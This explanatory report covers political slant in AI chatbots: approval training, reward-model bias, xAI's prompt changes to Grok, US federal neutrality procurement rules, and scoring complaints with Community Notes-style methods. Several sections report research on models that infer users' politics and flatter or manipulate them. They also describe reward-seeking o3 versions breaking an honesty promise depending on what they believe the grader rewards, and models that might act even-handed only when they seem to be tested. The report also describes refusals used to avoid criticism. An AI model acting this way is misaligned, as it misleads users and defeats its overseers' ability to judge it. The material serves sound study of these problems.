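So far the model has had to give everyone the same kind of answer. If it can tell which party a user supports, it can get 75% approval by agreeing with that user, compared with 60% for an even-handed answer. Balancing the number of users from each party doesn't prevent this, because each party's supporters rate only the answers they receive. The company would see approval rise and might think the chatbot had improved.

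*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with a small Llama model and simulated users. The model inferred users' political opinions from their questions. It often agreed with them from the start, and training on simulated thumbs ratings made it agree more, even with extreme views. In separate therapy-style conversations, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad answers, so the experiment shows what training can do with such ratings but not how often real people give them.

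The six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested changed their answers when the user stated a party affiliation. Training on approval could have caused this, but they didn't compare the models before and after such training.

The outcome also changes if partisans really prefer even-handed answers. Suppose they approve of 70% of even-handed answers, 60% of answers that favour their own side and 20% of answers that favour the other. With equal numbers of A and B supporters, even-handed answers get 70% approval and slanted ones get 40%. If the model knows the user's party and favours it, slanted answers get 60%, which is still lower. No mixture of A and B supporters would give a slanted answer the higher approval rate.

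### Which answers partisans approve of

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, collected real ratings that resemble the first version of the example. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers to prompts on 20 divisive issues, adapted from Reddit posts. Each person gave their own position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. Besides its ordinary answers, GPT-5.4 wrote one-sided answers for each position and balanced answers with a short paragraph for each side. The table shows average agreement with "I approve of this AI response" on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), so the scores are not the shares of people who approved.

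| GPT-5.4's answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary answer, no stance requested | 0.60 | 0.72 |

When both sides supply equal numbers of ratings, the balanced answers rank highest. One side would have to supply roughly 78% of the ratings before its one-sided answers ranked above the balanced ones. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers, which liberals liked better, would rank above the balanced ones once liberals supplied about 73%. As a group of raters becomes more lopsided, it may therefore reward a mild slant before it rewards a strong one.

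When the model knows the user's side, an answer that agrees with the user scores 0.06 points higher on average than a balanced one. That is less than half the gap in the invented example, if the two scales are read the same way. The difference varies widely by issue. When a balanced answer replaced one that took their side, conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion and liberals' fell by 14% on police funding. One participant rejected a balanced answer with the words "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

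The question raters are asked also matters. When Stray and colleagues asked whether an answer was fair, one-sided answers favoring the rater's side scored at most 2% higher than balanced ones. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, partisans even rated unslanted answers higher in quality than answers slanted toward their own side. Training on judgments of fairness or quality may therefore reward a model much less for taking sides than training on approval does. But people in both studies were reading answers to somebody else's question, and they might be less generous to the other side in their own conversations.

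### Whether raters or reward models lean left

OpenAI's models lean left by American standards, but there is little direct evidence that left-leaning raters are the cause. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Anthropic's raters were largely white crowd workers, some of whom the company selected for their writing skill. Neither fact shows how they vote. The dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) includes groups of raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by party.

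*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) compared three families of open models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The original versions were close to neutral, and the later versions were clearly further left. The original versions often answered badly, though, so their positions are uncertain. The comparison suggests that the shift came after pre-training, but it doesn't show that raters' choices caused it, because the later stages of training can also include example answers and written guidelines.

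In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements about the same topics. Three open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, though the pattern reversed on taxes. The researchers then trained new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, after removing the little political content they found in the training data. In 11 of 12 cases, these models also favoured the left-leaning statements. Differences in wording didn't explain most of this, and the researchers left the cause open. Their result shows that a reward model can lean left without learning from anyone's political preferences.

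*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven open reward models from 2023 with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The models best matched people from the South with less formal education, and matched people with more extreme political views relatively poorly. The order of how closely they matched each party's supporters was similar across models, which suggests a common source. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group barely improved its match with that group.

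Part of that source may be the underlying language model. Engineers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same human preferences. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. The same difference appeared in the original Gemma and Llama models, and it persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data. Love and freedom aren't opposite ends of a partisan scale, but the result means that a perfectly balanced group of raters might still produce a reward model that leans.

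All these tests used open models, and the reward models inside ChatGPT or Claude may behave differently.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model can also learn to work out what its grader will reward and aim for that, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

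*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then gave both copies the same task. They mainly tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish a coding job only by breaking a promise to be honest.

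| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version depended far more on what it believed about the grader. None of the tasks was political, and the grader was an automated process, not a crowd of users. Still, the finding complicates any attempt to train for political balance, because a model might learn to be even-handed only when a prompt looks like a test of neutrality and take sides otherwise. Højmark and colleagues warn that correcting such a model may only teach it which behaviour earns rewards in which setting. Nobody has yet used their method to check whether this happens with political answers.

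### Remedies and their costs

Developers can combine the same ratings in different ways. Applied to the first version of the example, the main options favour different answers.

| Rule for combining ratings | Equal numbers, party hidden | A supplies 80%, party hidden | Model knows the user's party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ratings | Even-handed | Favours A | Favours the user's side |
| Average after giving each party half the weight | Even-handed | Even-handed | Favours the user's side |
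| Lower of the two parties' averages | Even-handed | Even-handed | Even-handed, if both parties rate every kind of answer |

The simplest fix is to give each party equal weight, but this makes the average less precise. If 800 of 1,000 ratings come from A, each rating from B has to count four times as much as one from A, and the weighted average is only about as reliable as an unweighted average of 640 ratings. Recruiting a balanced group avoids this but costs money. The raters in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* earned between $28 and $90 an hour. In either case, the developer has to know the raters' politics, which most users haven't disclosed.

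The last rule in the table needs a separate score for each party. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) names two training methods, MaxMin-RLHF and Group Robust Preference Optimization, that give priority to the worst-off group in this way. Supporters of each party would have to rate answers from the other side's conversations, so the developer couldn't rely on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give in their own. The rule also gives a lot of power to whichever group is hardest to please. If B's supporters disliked every answer about abortion, their slight preferences among those answers would decide what everyone saw.

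Separate scores have other problems. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that group membership may be ambiguous or change over time, that narrow groups leave too few ratings to learn from, and that broad groups hide internal disagreements. Political parties are broad groups, and in Stray and colleagues' data, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether people were generally liberal or conservative.

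Some researchers go further and give each person their own reward model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that nobody rates enough answers to train one from scratch, so these methods describe each person as a mixture of a few shared patterns. How the developer uses the personal models matters more than how accurate they are. If each user's chatbot maximises that user's own score, the partisans in the example will always get the answer that agrees with them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) instead proposes using personal reward models as a jury, so that several people's preferences influence each answer. OpenAI promised more personalisation after the GPT-4o episode. If that extends to political content and the company rewards satisfaction, partisans may get only answers that agree with them.

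A developer can also keep one reward model but have it estimate the spread of opinion as well as the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues built such models and found that they could detect when raters had applied conflicting standards. In the example, a pro-A answer has a wide spread and an even-handed one a narrow spread, so a developer could penalise answers that divide people. The developer wouldn't need to know any rater's party, but the penalty would also apply to a true statement that one side dislikes.

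Other remedies don't rely on approval. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), an AI judge compares each answer with a deliberately left-wing one and a deliberately right-wing one, and places it on a scale between them. A second score, for helpfulness, keeps the model from scoring well with empty or noncommittal replies. The drawback is that the judge and the two comparison answers define the centre, and AI models have been poor at predicting what partisans will see as biased. Williams and colleagues found that using an AI judge to filter out bad conversations during training helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

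Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with the user. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. This penalty would not remove sycophancy the model already had, and the developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement. On political questions, the developer would also have to distinguish a model that adopts the user's opinion from one that would give anyone the same answer, which means asking the question again as a user from the other party.

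## Grok, federal procurement rules and the incentives of developers

During 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI repeatedly changed Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, after Musk and other users complained that it was too left-wing. xAI made many of these changes by rewriting Grok's system prompt, which is much quicker than collecting ratings and retraining a model. One person's complaint could therefore change the answers every user on X got the next day. US developers have also faced pressure from the federal government, which attaches conditions to the AI it buys, and from left-wing campaigners who want people to stop using ChatGPT.

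### How complaints changed Grok's answers

In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called this an "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, he released a new version the next day, which answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". Musk is known for worrying about low birth rates, as Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) points out. The question has no correct answer, so the new version replaced one debatable opinion with another that Musk preferred, without making Grok more accurate.

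The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a second case, which involved factual questions about political violence. In mid-May Grok wouldn't say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". In June it said that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. A user complained that Grok was too progressive, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July xAI had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, and Grok now said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

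The June and July answers don't strictly contradict each other, because one side could commit more attacks while the other killed more people. A good answer would give both figures. But Musk objected to the June answer's sources without identifying an error in it.

The new instruction also affected conversations unrelated to the complaint. In early July Grok posted antisemitic comments, described Hitler as a capable leader and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction. On 11 July it told Grok not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media, and four days later it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

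The New York Times measured the overall effect with 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. Its reporters recreated older versions of Grok by giving the model system prompts xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on the economy and the role of government. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage from the Times quoted by FlowingData (2025). A business version of Grok, which lacked xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers. The Brookings researchers thought xAI had probably shifted Grok through further training, but the Times results suggest that the prompts alone could have caused much of the shift.

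Musk's general complaint had some support, since respondents from both parties had rated xAI's models as left-leaning in Westwood and colleagues' first survey. The evidence conflicts on where Grok stood after the changes. Respondents in the second survey still placed it furthest left. Brookings found that it had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since 2024, but Pew's political typology quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". In tests in 2026, Grok leaned left in June but nearly always chose Republican candidates in October.

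### Whether other chatbots followed

Brookings found no evidence that other mainstream chatbots had become more conservative to suit the new US administration. In late 2025 its researchers gave the 62 statements of the Political Compass and the 16 questions of the Pew quiz to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok. They posed each item three times in fresh conversations, used the most common answer, and compared the results with an analysis from 2024. Apart from Grok, the chatbots that answered were still left of centre.

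However, Gemini refused to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the version before it. The quizzes can't show whether either model had shifted politically, so the finding depends mostly on ChatGPT, Llama and the older Claude. The researchers also ran their test before federal contracts had to include any rules on political neutrality. The finding is good evidence against a quick and general shift to the right in 2025, but it can't show how those rules have affected developers since.

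The same study included two chatbots made for conservatives. Gab's Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question and rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20, though its answers to 42.5% of the questions differed between attempts. Truth Search, from Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, yet Pew's quiz put it in a left-wing group called the "outsider left". A user who judged Truth Search by its owner or sources would probably have been wrong about its answers, at least as the quiz scored them.

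### A complaint that anyone could check

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of the American Founding Fathers, US senators from the 1800s and Nazis. Conservatives saw the pictures as proof of a "woke" agenda in the technology industry. Brookings suggests that Google may have overcorrected for racial bias in training. Varying the race and sex of the people in a picture makes sense when someone asks for a group of doctors, but it produces errors when they ask for the men who signed the Declaration of Independence.

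A Democrat and a Republican could compare the pictures with the historical record and agree that they were wrong, which isn't possible with a list of threats to civilization. The critics' complaint about Google's motives was harder to check, because nobody could tell from a picture why the model drew it that way.

Trump later used the incident to justify an executive order, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order doesn't name Google but describes a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. It also mentions a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people while doing so for people of other races. Anyone can check that complaint too with a paired-prompt test, by sending both requests and comparing the results.

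### What the federal government asks of vendors

Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok's antisemitic outputs. It applies to the language models that federal agencies buy and leaves the private market alone. Agencies may buy only models developed according to two principles:

- *Truth-seeking:* a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
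- *Ideological neutrality:* a model is a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The second principle partly concerns intentions. A model that leans left because of its training text might satisfy the ban on intentional partisan judgments and still fail to be a neutral tool. A vendor can also meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, so a company might be able to defend a deliberate slant by disclosing it.

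The principles can also conflict. The order lists systemic racism and unconscious bias among the concepts it associates with DEI. If an official asks for a summary of research on discrimination in hiring, a truthful answer may have to discuss both concepts. Someone who sees them as dogma could call that answer biased, while someone who accepts the research could call an answer biased for leaving them out.

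Russell Vought, the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the order in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, resources for users, and a way for users to give feedback on outputs that violate the principles. A general email inbox is enough for this feedback. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, if they decide they need more information. The Washington Examiner overstated these requirements when it reported, in *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*, that Vought had directed vendors to measure and disclose political bias.

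The guidance therefore requires every vendor to have a channel for complaints, but many may never have to provide a measurement of slant. Agencies also had until 11 March 2026 to set up procedures for employees to report outputs that break the principles. Those reports will reflect the employees' politics as well as the model's answers. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

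The order and the guidance both remained in effect in late 2026, although the guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies have implemented them differently. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, wrote a standard contract clause. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia disliked parts of the draft, including the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). The final version, which took effect on 19 October 2026, mostly dropped that phrase, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). It requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to produce a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively.

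In other respects the clause gives the government more control. Officials may run automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor they choose, and may suspend a model at any time. Vendors must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The law firm Wiley Rein says in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change again.

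The Pentagon has followed the order more closely. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), on 20 October it sent its purchasing officials model contract language for enforcing the two principles and reminded them that compliance is mandatory. Its branches can adapt the language to the risks of each purchase. A developer that sells to several agencies may therefore face different neutrality requirements for the same model.

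### Pressure from the left

The best-known left-wing campaign against a chatbot concerns the company more than the chatbot's answers. Activists started QuitGPT in early 2026 after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to the pro-Trump group MAGA Inc. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* lists OpenAI's government contracts as another grievance. Futurism reports that the organisers also object to Immigration and Customs Enforcement's recruitment tool, which is based on ChatGPT, and to the effects of sycophancy on mental health. A software developer who cancelled a $20 monthly subscription described Brockman's donation as the last straw.

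Nobody knows how many people have taken part in the boycott. The organisers claimed in March that 2.5 million people had cancelled, promised to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott, according to Everything-PR, which had not verified the figure. That total counts someone who shared one post the same as someone who deleted an account. QuitGPT's later site, *Bleeding the Future*, says the campaign inspired "millions of people to delete ChatGPT", which the earlier figure doesn't support.

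These complaints aren't about the slant of ChatGPT's answers, so OpenAI couldn't measure that slant by counting them, however accurately. They could still affect how people judge the answers. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, Democrats who read about Sam Altman's donation to Trump's inaugural fund were more likely to call ChatGPT biased against them, even though the chatbot hadn't changed.

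OpenAI's reputation has become more partisan. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which scores the companies that Americans name most often, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gap for Anthropic was 1 point, even though it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to let its technology be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

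The pollsters surveyed 18,523 people in February and March, but each person rated only three companies. Axios (2026) gives a sample of 325 people per company, which might include about 110 from each party. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, chance could move a partisan gap by about five points in either direction. OpenAI's 12-point gap would then be a real difference, but Anthropic's true gap could be several points rather than the 1 point measured.

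In the poll, Republicans liked OpenAI more than Democrats did, even though its models lean left by American standards. Scores for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X also became more partisan, so QuitGPT is unlikely to be the main cause. Axios points to Trump's enthusiasm for AI and to fears about jobs, which were more common among Democrats. The poll asked about reputation, not bias, but it suggests that a company's standing with each party can change independently of what its chatbot writes.

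### What a developer gains from responding

A company can see a complaint with a million views, but it has to look for a slant that nobody has noticed. This gives it a reason to start by fixing the answers that people complain about, which can create a slant even if every complaint is correct.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 slanted answers, 50 leaning left and 50 leaning right. Conservatives notice and report 40% of the left-leaning answers, liberals report 10% of the right-leaning ones, and the company fixes every reported answer.

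| | Answers that lean left | Answers that lean right |
|---|---|---|
| Before the complaints | 50 | 50 |
| Reported and fixed | 20 | 5 |
| Still slanted | 30 | 45 |

The chatbot now gives fewer slanted answers, but it has gone from balanced to leaning right overall. If the reporting rates were reversed, it would lean left. To avoid a lean either way, the company would have to search for slant in both directions itself.

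Developers can also protect themselves by having their chatbots avoid answering. A refusal takes almost no effort to produce and gives critics little to quote. Grok's vague reply in May about political violence was safer for xAI than its more informative one in June, which led to a public row. Gemini refused to take the Brookings quizzes, so it also avoided a left-wing or right-wing score. Declining to state an opinion on abortion is reasonable, but a developer whose chatbot says "experts disagree" when they mostly agree has sacrificed accuracy to avoid a complaint. Contract terms that let officials suspend a model for "unsolicited ideological content", without defining the phrase, could encourage the same caution.

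Other companies may decide to serve one side. A chatbot used equally by Democrats and Republicans risks losing half its users if it openly favours a party, whereas a small conservative platform has few liberal users to lose. In the fact-checking experiment, most people who were given a choice picked the chatbot on their own side, so there is probably a market for partisan chatbots. xAI has served two markets at once, offering users on X a version shaped by Musk's preferences and businesses a more neutral one.

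### Accusations from politicians

Research on American elections suggests that belief in media bias can grow even when coverage doesn't become more slanted. In January 1988, 12% of people in a random sample said that news coverage of the presidential election had a liberal bias. By November 1996 the figure was 43%. *Elite Cues and Media Bias in Presidential Campaigns* (Watts, Domke and colleagues, 1999) compared the rise with how favourably the news had treated each candidate in the 1988, 1992 and 1996 campaigns, and with how often it had reported on media bias. The treatment of the candidates didn't explain the rise. Public belief followed the reports about bias more closely, and most of the accusations in these reports came from conservative politicians and commentators.

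Three elections are weak evidence about causes, and other things changed over those years. Tone is also only one kind of slant, and journalists could have covered both candidates in the same tone while choosing stories that suited one party. But in the warning experiment with ChatGPT, researchers assigned the accusations at random, and its results make it more plausible that accusations can raise perceived bias by themselves.

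Politicians may have reasons to make such accusations whether or not they believe them. *The politics of conservative elites and the "liberal media" argument* (Domke et al., 1999) studied the same three campaigns and concluded that conservatives' criticism of the media was at least partly strategic. A politician who calls a chatbot biased might pressure the company into making its answers friendlier, or at least persuade supporters to distrust them. Liberals could use the same tactic now that they see AI companies as close to Trump.

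A strategic accusation can still be true, however, and conservatives have had good reasons to complain about OpenAI's models.

### Why firms may need outside pressure

A company that ignored political complaints would have few other ways to notice some kinds of slant. Users who like an answer seldom report that it favours them, and in Fisher and colleagues' experiment more than half of the people who used a slanted model probably didn't notice the slant. A developer's employees may share the same blind spots. Google released an image generator with an obvious fault, and people outside the company made the fault a public issue.

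Pressure may also have encouraged companies to measure slant. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias within four months of Trump's order. The timing doesn't prove that the order prompted them, and Anthropic had been working on even-handedness since before the order. Brookings complains that the companies disclose too little for outsiders to know whether the tests are sound or easy to game, but publishing them at least gives critics something specific to examine.

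The effect of pressure on a company depends on what the company has to do to satisfy it. Musk wanted particular answers changed, and xAI could satisfy him without making Grok any fairer. Critics of Gemini's pictures could point to errors that Google needed to correct whether or not it agreed with their politics. Federal agencies could make more use of the paired prompts that Vought's guidance leaves optional. A vendor would pass a test based on these prompts by giving both parties equally good help, and the same test would work under a Democratic administration.

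## Community Notes and the use of complaints as evidence

In 1985, Vallone and colleagues gave three reasons not to take protests about media bias at face value. The media are sometimes biased, so a protest doesn't show that the protester misjudged the coverage. Some partisans protest to win better treatment in future, and may not have perceived any bias. And people who think the coverage is fair, or who like its slant, rarely say so, so protests give a distorted picture of what the audience thinks.

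All three warnings apply to complaints about chatbots. The silence of satisfied users can mislead a developer even when every complaint is sincere.

### Equal complaint counts and unequal treatment

Suppose a chatbot has 500,000 users in party A and 500,000 in party B, and each of them reads one even-handed political answer. In both parties, 15% of users think the answer is hostile to their side. A's supporters report 5% of these cases, perhaps because politicians have urged them to, while B's supporters report 2%. The number of complaints from each party is

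users × share who see hostility × share of those who report it

which gives 3,750 complaints from A and 1,500 from B. A manager who saw only these totals might conclude that the chatbot was unfair to A and tell engineers to adjust the answers until the totals matched.

Suppose the adjustment shifts perceived hostility from party A to party B, but a + b stays at 30%, where a and b are the shares of each party who see hostility. The totals match when 5% × a equals 2% × b, which gives a = 8.6% and b = 21.4%.

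| | A's supporters who see hostility | B's supporters who see hostility | Complaints from A | Complaints from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed answers | 15% | 15% | 3,750 | 1,500 |
| After the adjustment | 8.6% | 21.4% | 2,143 | 2,143 |

B's supporters now see hostility two and a half times as often as A's, and just as many people as before think the chatbot is against them. But the company's figures look better, because both sides now file the same number of complaints and the total has fallen by 18%, from 5,250 to 4,286.

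### What one complaint is worth

Even a single complaint is some evidence of slant. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely people are to complain about a slanted answer than about a balanced one.

Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's political answers lean towards B and the rest are even-handed. A's supporters see hostility in 15% of the even-handed answers, as before, and in 45% of those that lean towards B. If they complain about the same fraction of the hostility they see in both kinds of answer, a complaint is three times as likely when the answer leans towards B. By Bayes' rule, a complaint therefore triples the odds that the answer leans towards B, from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises the probability from 10% to 25%.

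A complaint from one of B's own supporters that an answer favours B is stronger evidence. Suppose these supporters see a tilt towards their own side in 2% of even-handed answers and 15% of answers that favour B. Such a complaint is then 7.5 times as likely when the answer favours B, and it raises the probability that the answer does so to about 45%.

The table applies these rates to 100,000 answers, each read by one supporter of A and one of B. The reporting rates are still 5% and 2%.

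| Complaints that an answer favours B | From A's supporters | From B's supporters |
|---|---|---|
| About the 10,000 answers that lean towards B | 225 | 30 |
| About the 90,000 even-handed answers | 675 | 36 |
| Share of complaints that are correct | 25% | 45% |

Complaints from the favoured side are more reliable but much rarer. Even counting complaints from both parties, the company would hear about at most 255 of the 10,000 answers that lean. A lack of complaints about an answer is therefore almost no evidence that it is balanced.

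Several complaints are stronger evidence than one only if people reached their judgments separately. Two independent complaints from A's supporters would raise the probability from 10% to 50%. A thousand complaints from people who saw the same angry post might add little to the first. If a campaign told its followers to report every answer about immigration, regardless of content, they would be as likely to report a balanced answer as a slanted one, and the probability would stay at 10%.

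### How Community Notes scores agreement

Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on X, also gives special weight to judgments that people's politics would not predict. X users who sign up as contributors write notes that correct posts or add context, and other contributors rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful.

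The system began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. At first a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", which one large or well-organised group could achieve alone. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement. It uses *matrix factorisation*, a method that recommendation systems use to infer people's tastes from their past ratings. The model predicts the rating that contributor u will give note n as

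predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is how readily contributors in general call notes helpful.
- i_u is how lenient this contributor is compared with others.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the contributor and the note, as positions on a line with zero in the middle. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up.
- i_n is the helpfulness that remains after leniency and viewpoint have explained what they can. This is the note's score.

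Nobody tells the model what contributors' politics are. It starts from the ratings, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, and looks for the values that minimise

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared μ, i_u and i_n) + 0.03 × (sum of squared f_u and f_n)

The last two terms penalize large values. The penalty on i_n is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoints, so the model attributes support for a note to viewpoint where possible. A note gets a high score only when people with different viewpoints like it.

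An invented example shows the effect. Ten contributors rate a note, and each has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. Without any information about the note, the model would predict a rating of 0.4 from each of them. Holding those values fixed and minimising the formula gives these results:

| Ratings | Note's score (i_n) | Note's viewpoint (f_n) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten contributors at +1, all "helpful" | 0.10 | 0.50 |
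| Five at +1 and five at −1, all "helpful" | 0.59 | 0 |
| Five at +1 "helpful", five at −1 "unhelpful" | 0.10 | 0.50 |

In the 2022 version, Twitter published notes that scored at least 0.40 and labelled those that scored −0.08 or below unhelpful. Notes in between needed more ratings. Only the note with support from both camps passes. The note with ten helpful ratings from one camp would easily have passed the 84% rule, but here it scores no better than a note that the other camp rejected.

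The 2022 system then removed contributors whose early ratings had matched a note's provisional label less than 66% of the time. It also removed some contributors whose own notes had done badly, then ran the calculation again. X has since added more models and checks.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the method on Twitter users outside the programme. In a survey of 7,387 people, notes selected by matrix factorisation made readers 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, compared with 22% for notes selected by the 84% rule. Democrats found the new method's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans about 10 points. The researchers had used this survey to choose the algorithm, so the results may overstate its advantage. In a later survey of 15,935 people, the notes made readers 26% less likely to agree, with no significant difference between the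 parties.

In that later survey, nearly 80% of Democrats but about half of Republicans found the notes helpful. Some of those notes had scored too low for publication, so the gap may be smaller for published notes. The gap still suggests that people with different viewpoints can agree on a text that remains less popular with one party.

### Few notes, and late ones

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 2.3 million Community Notes with 213 million ratings and found that X had published 10.85% of the notes. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* gives almost the same figure, 10.9%. The rate is lowest on politically divisive subjects.

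| Topic | Share of notes published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

Notes can go unpublished for lack of ratings as well as because of disagreement. A note needs about ten ratings to have a realistic chance of publication, and many never get them. Published notes may not stay up, either. X displayed 10.0% of notes from November 2022 to July 2024, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of those later disappeared.

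Notes also arrive late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that notes rated helpful reached that status a median of 6.2 hours, and a mean of 21.7 hours, after they were written. Research cited in *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) put the median delay from the original post at 18.1 hours. On average, posts had received half their reposts within 6.25 hours. If the rate of reposting kept halving every 6.25 hours, about 87% of reposts would have happened before the note appeared.

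The notes that do appear seem accurate and effective. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which 97% of the COVID vaccine notes examined were entirely accurate, and another in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, but other researchers carried out both studies.

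The share of Community Notes rated helpful began to fall in May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). X has changed the system several times since 2025. In September 2025 it began to let AI systems write notes, while human contributors still decided which ones it published. By September 2026 the number of notes published each day had risen by 86%. One AI writer, run by SpaceXAI, wrote 52% of the notes published in June 2026.

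In November 2025, after public criticism of the delays, X also announced a pilot of a new scoring method, according to a submission in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025). In July 2026, Musk said X would send users direct messages about posts that receive a note (Campbell, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*, 2026).

AI has increased the number of notes, but not the amount of human judgment available to rate them. Arora and colleagues calculated that the number of notes grew by 59% and ratings per note fell by 35% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. SpaceXAI's note writer deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail, to save raters' time.

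### Sorting complaints about a chatbot

A developer could treat each complaint as a note. Contributors would see the user's request, the chatbot's answer and a specific objection, such as "this leaves out the cost of capital trials", and rate whether the objection is fair. The Community Notes formula would then give each complaint a score and a viewpoint. This serves roughly the same purpose as splitting ratings into a shared part and a partisan part, but the developer wouldn't have to ask anyone's party.

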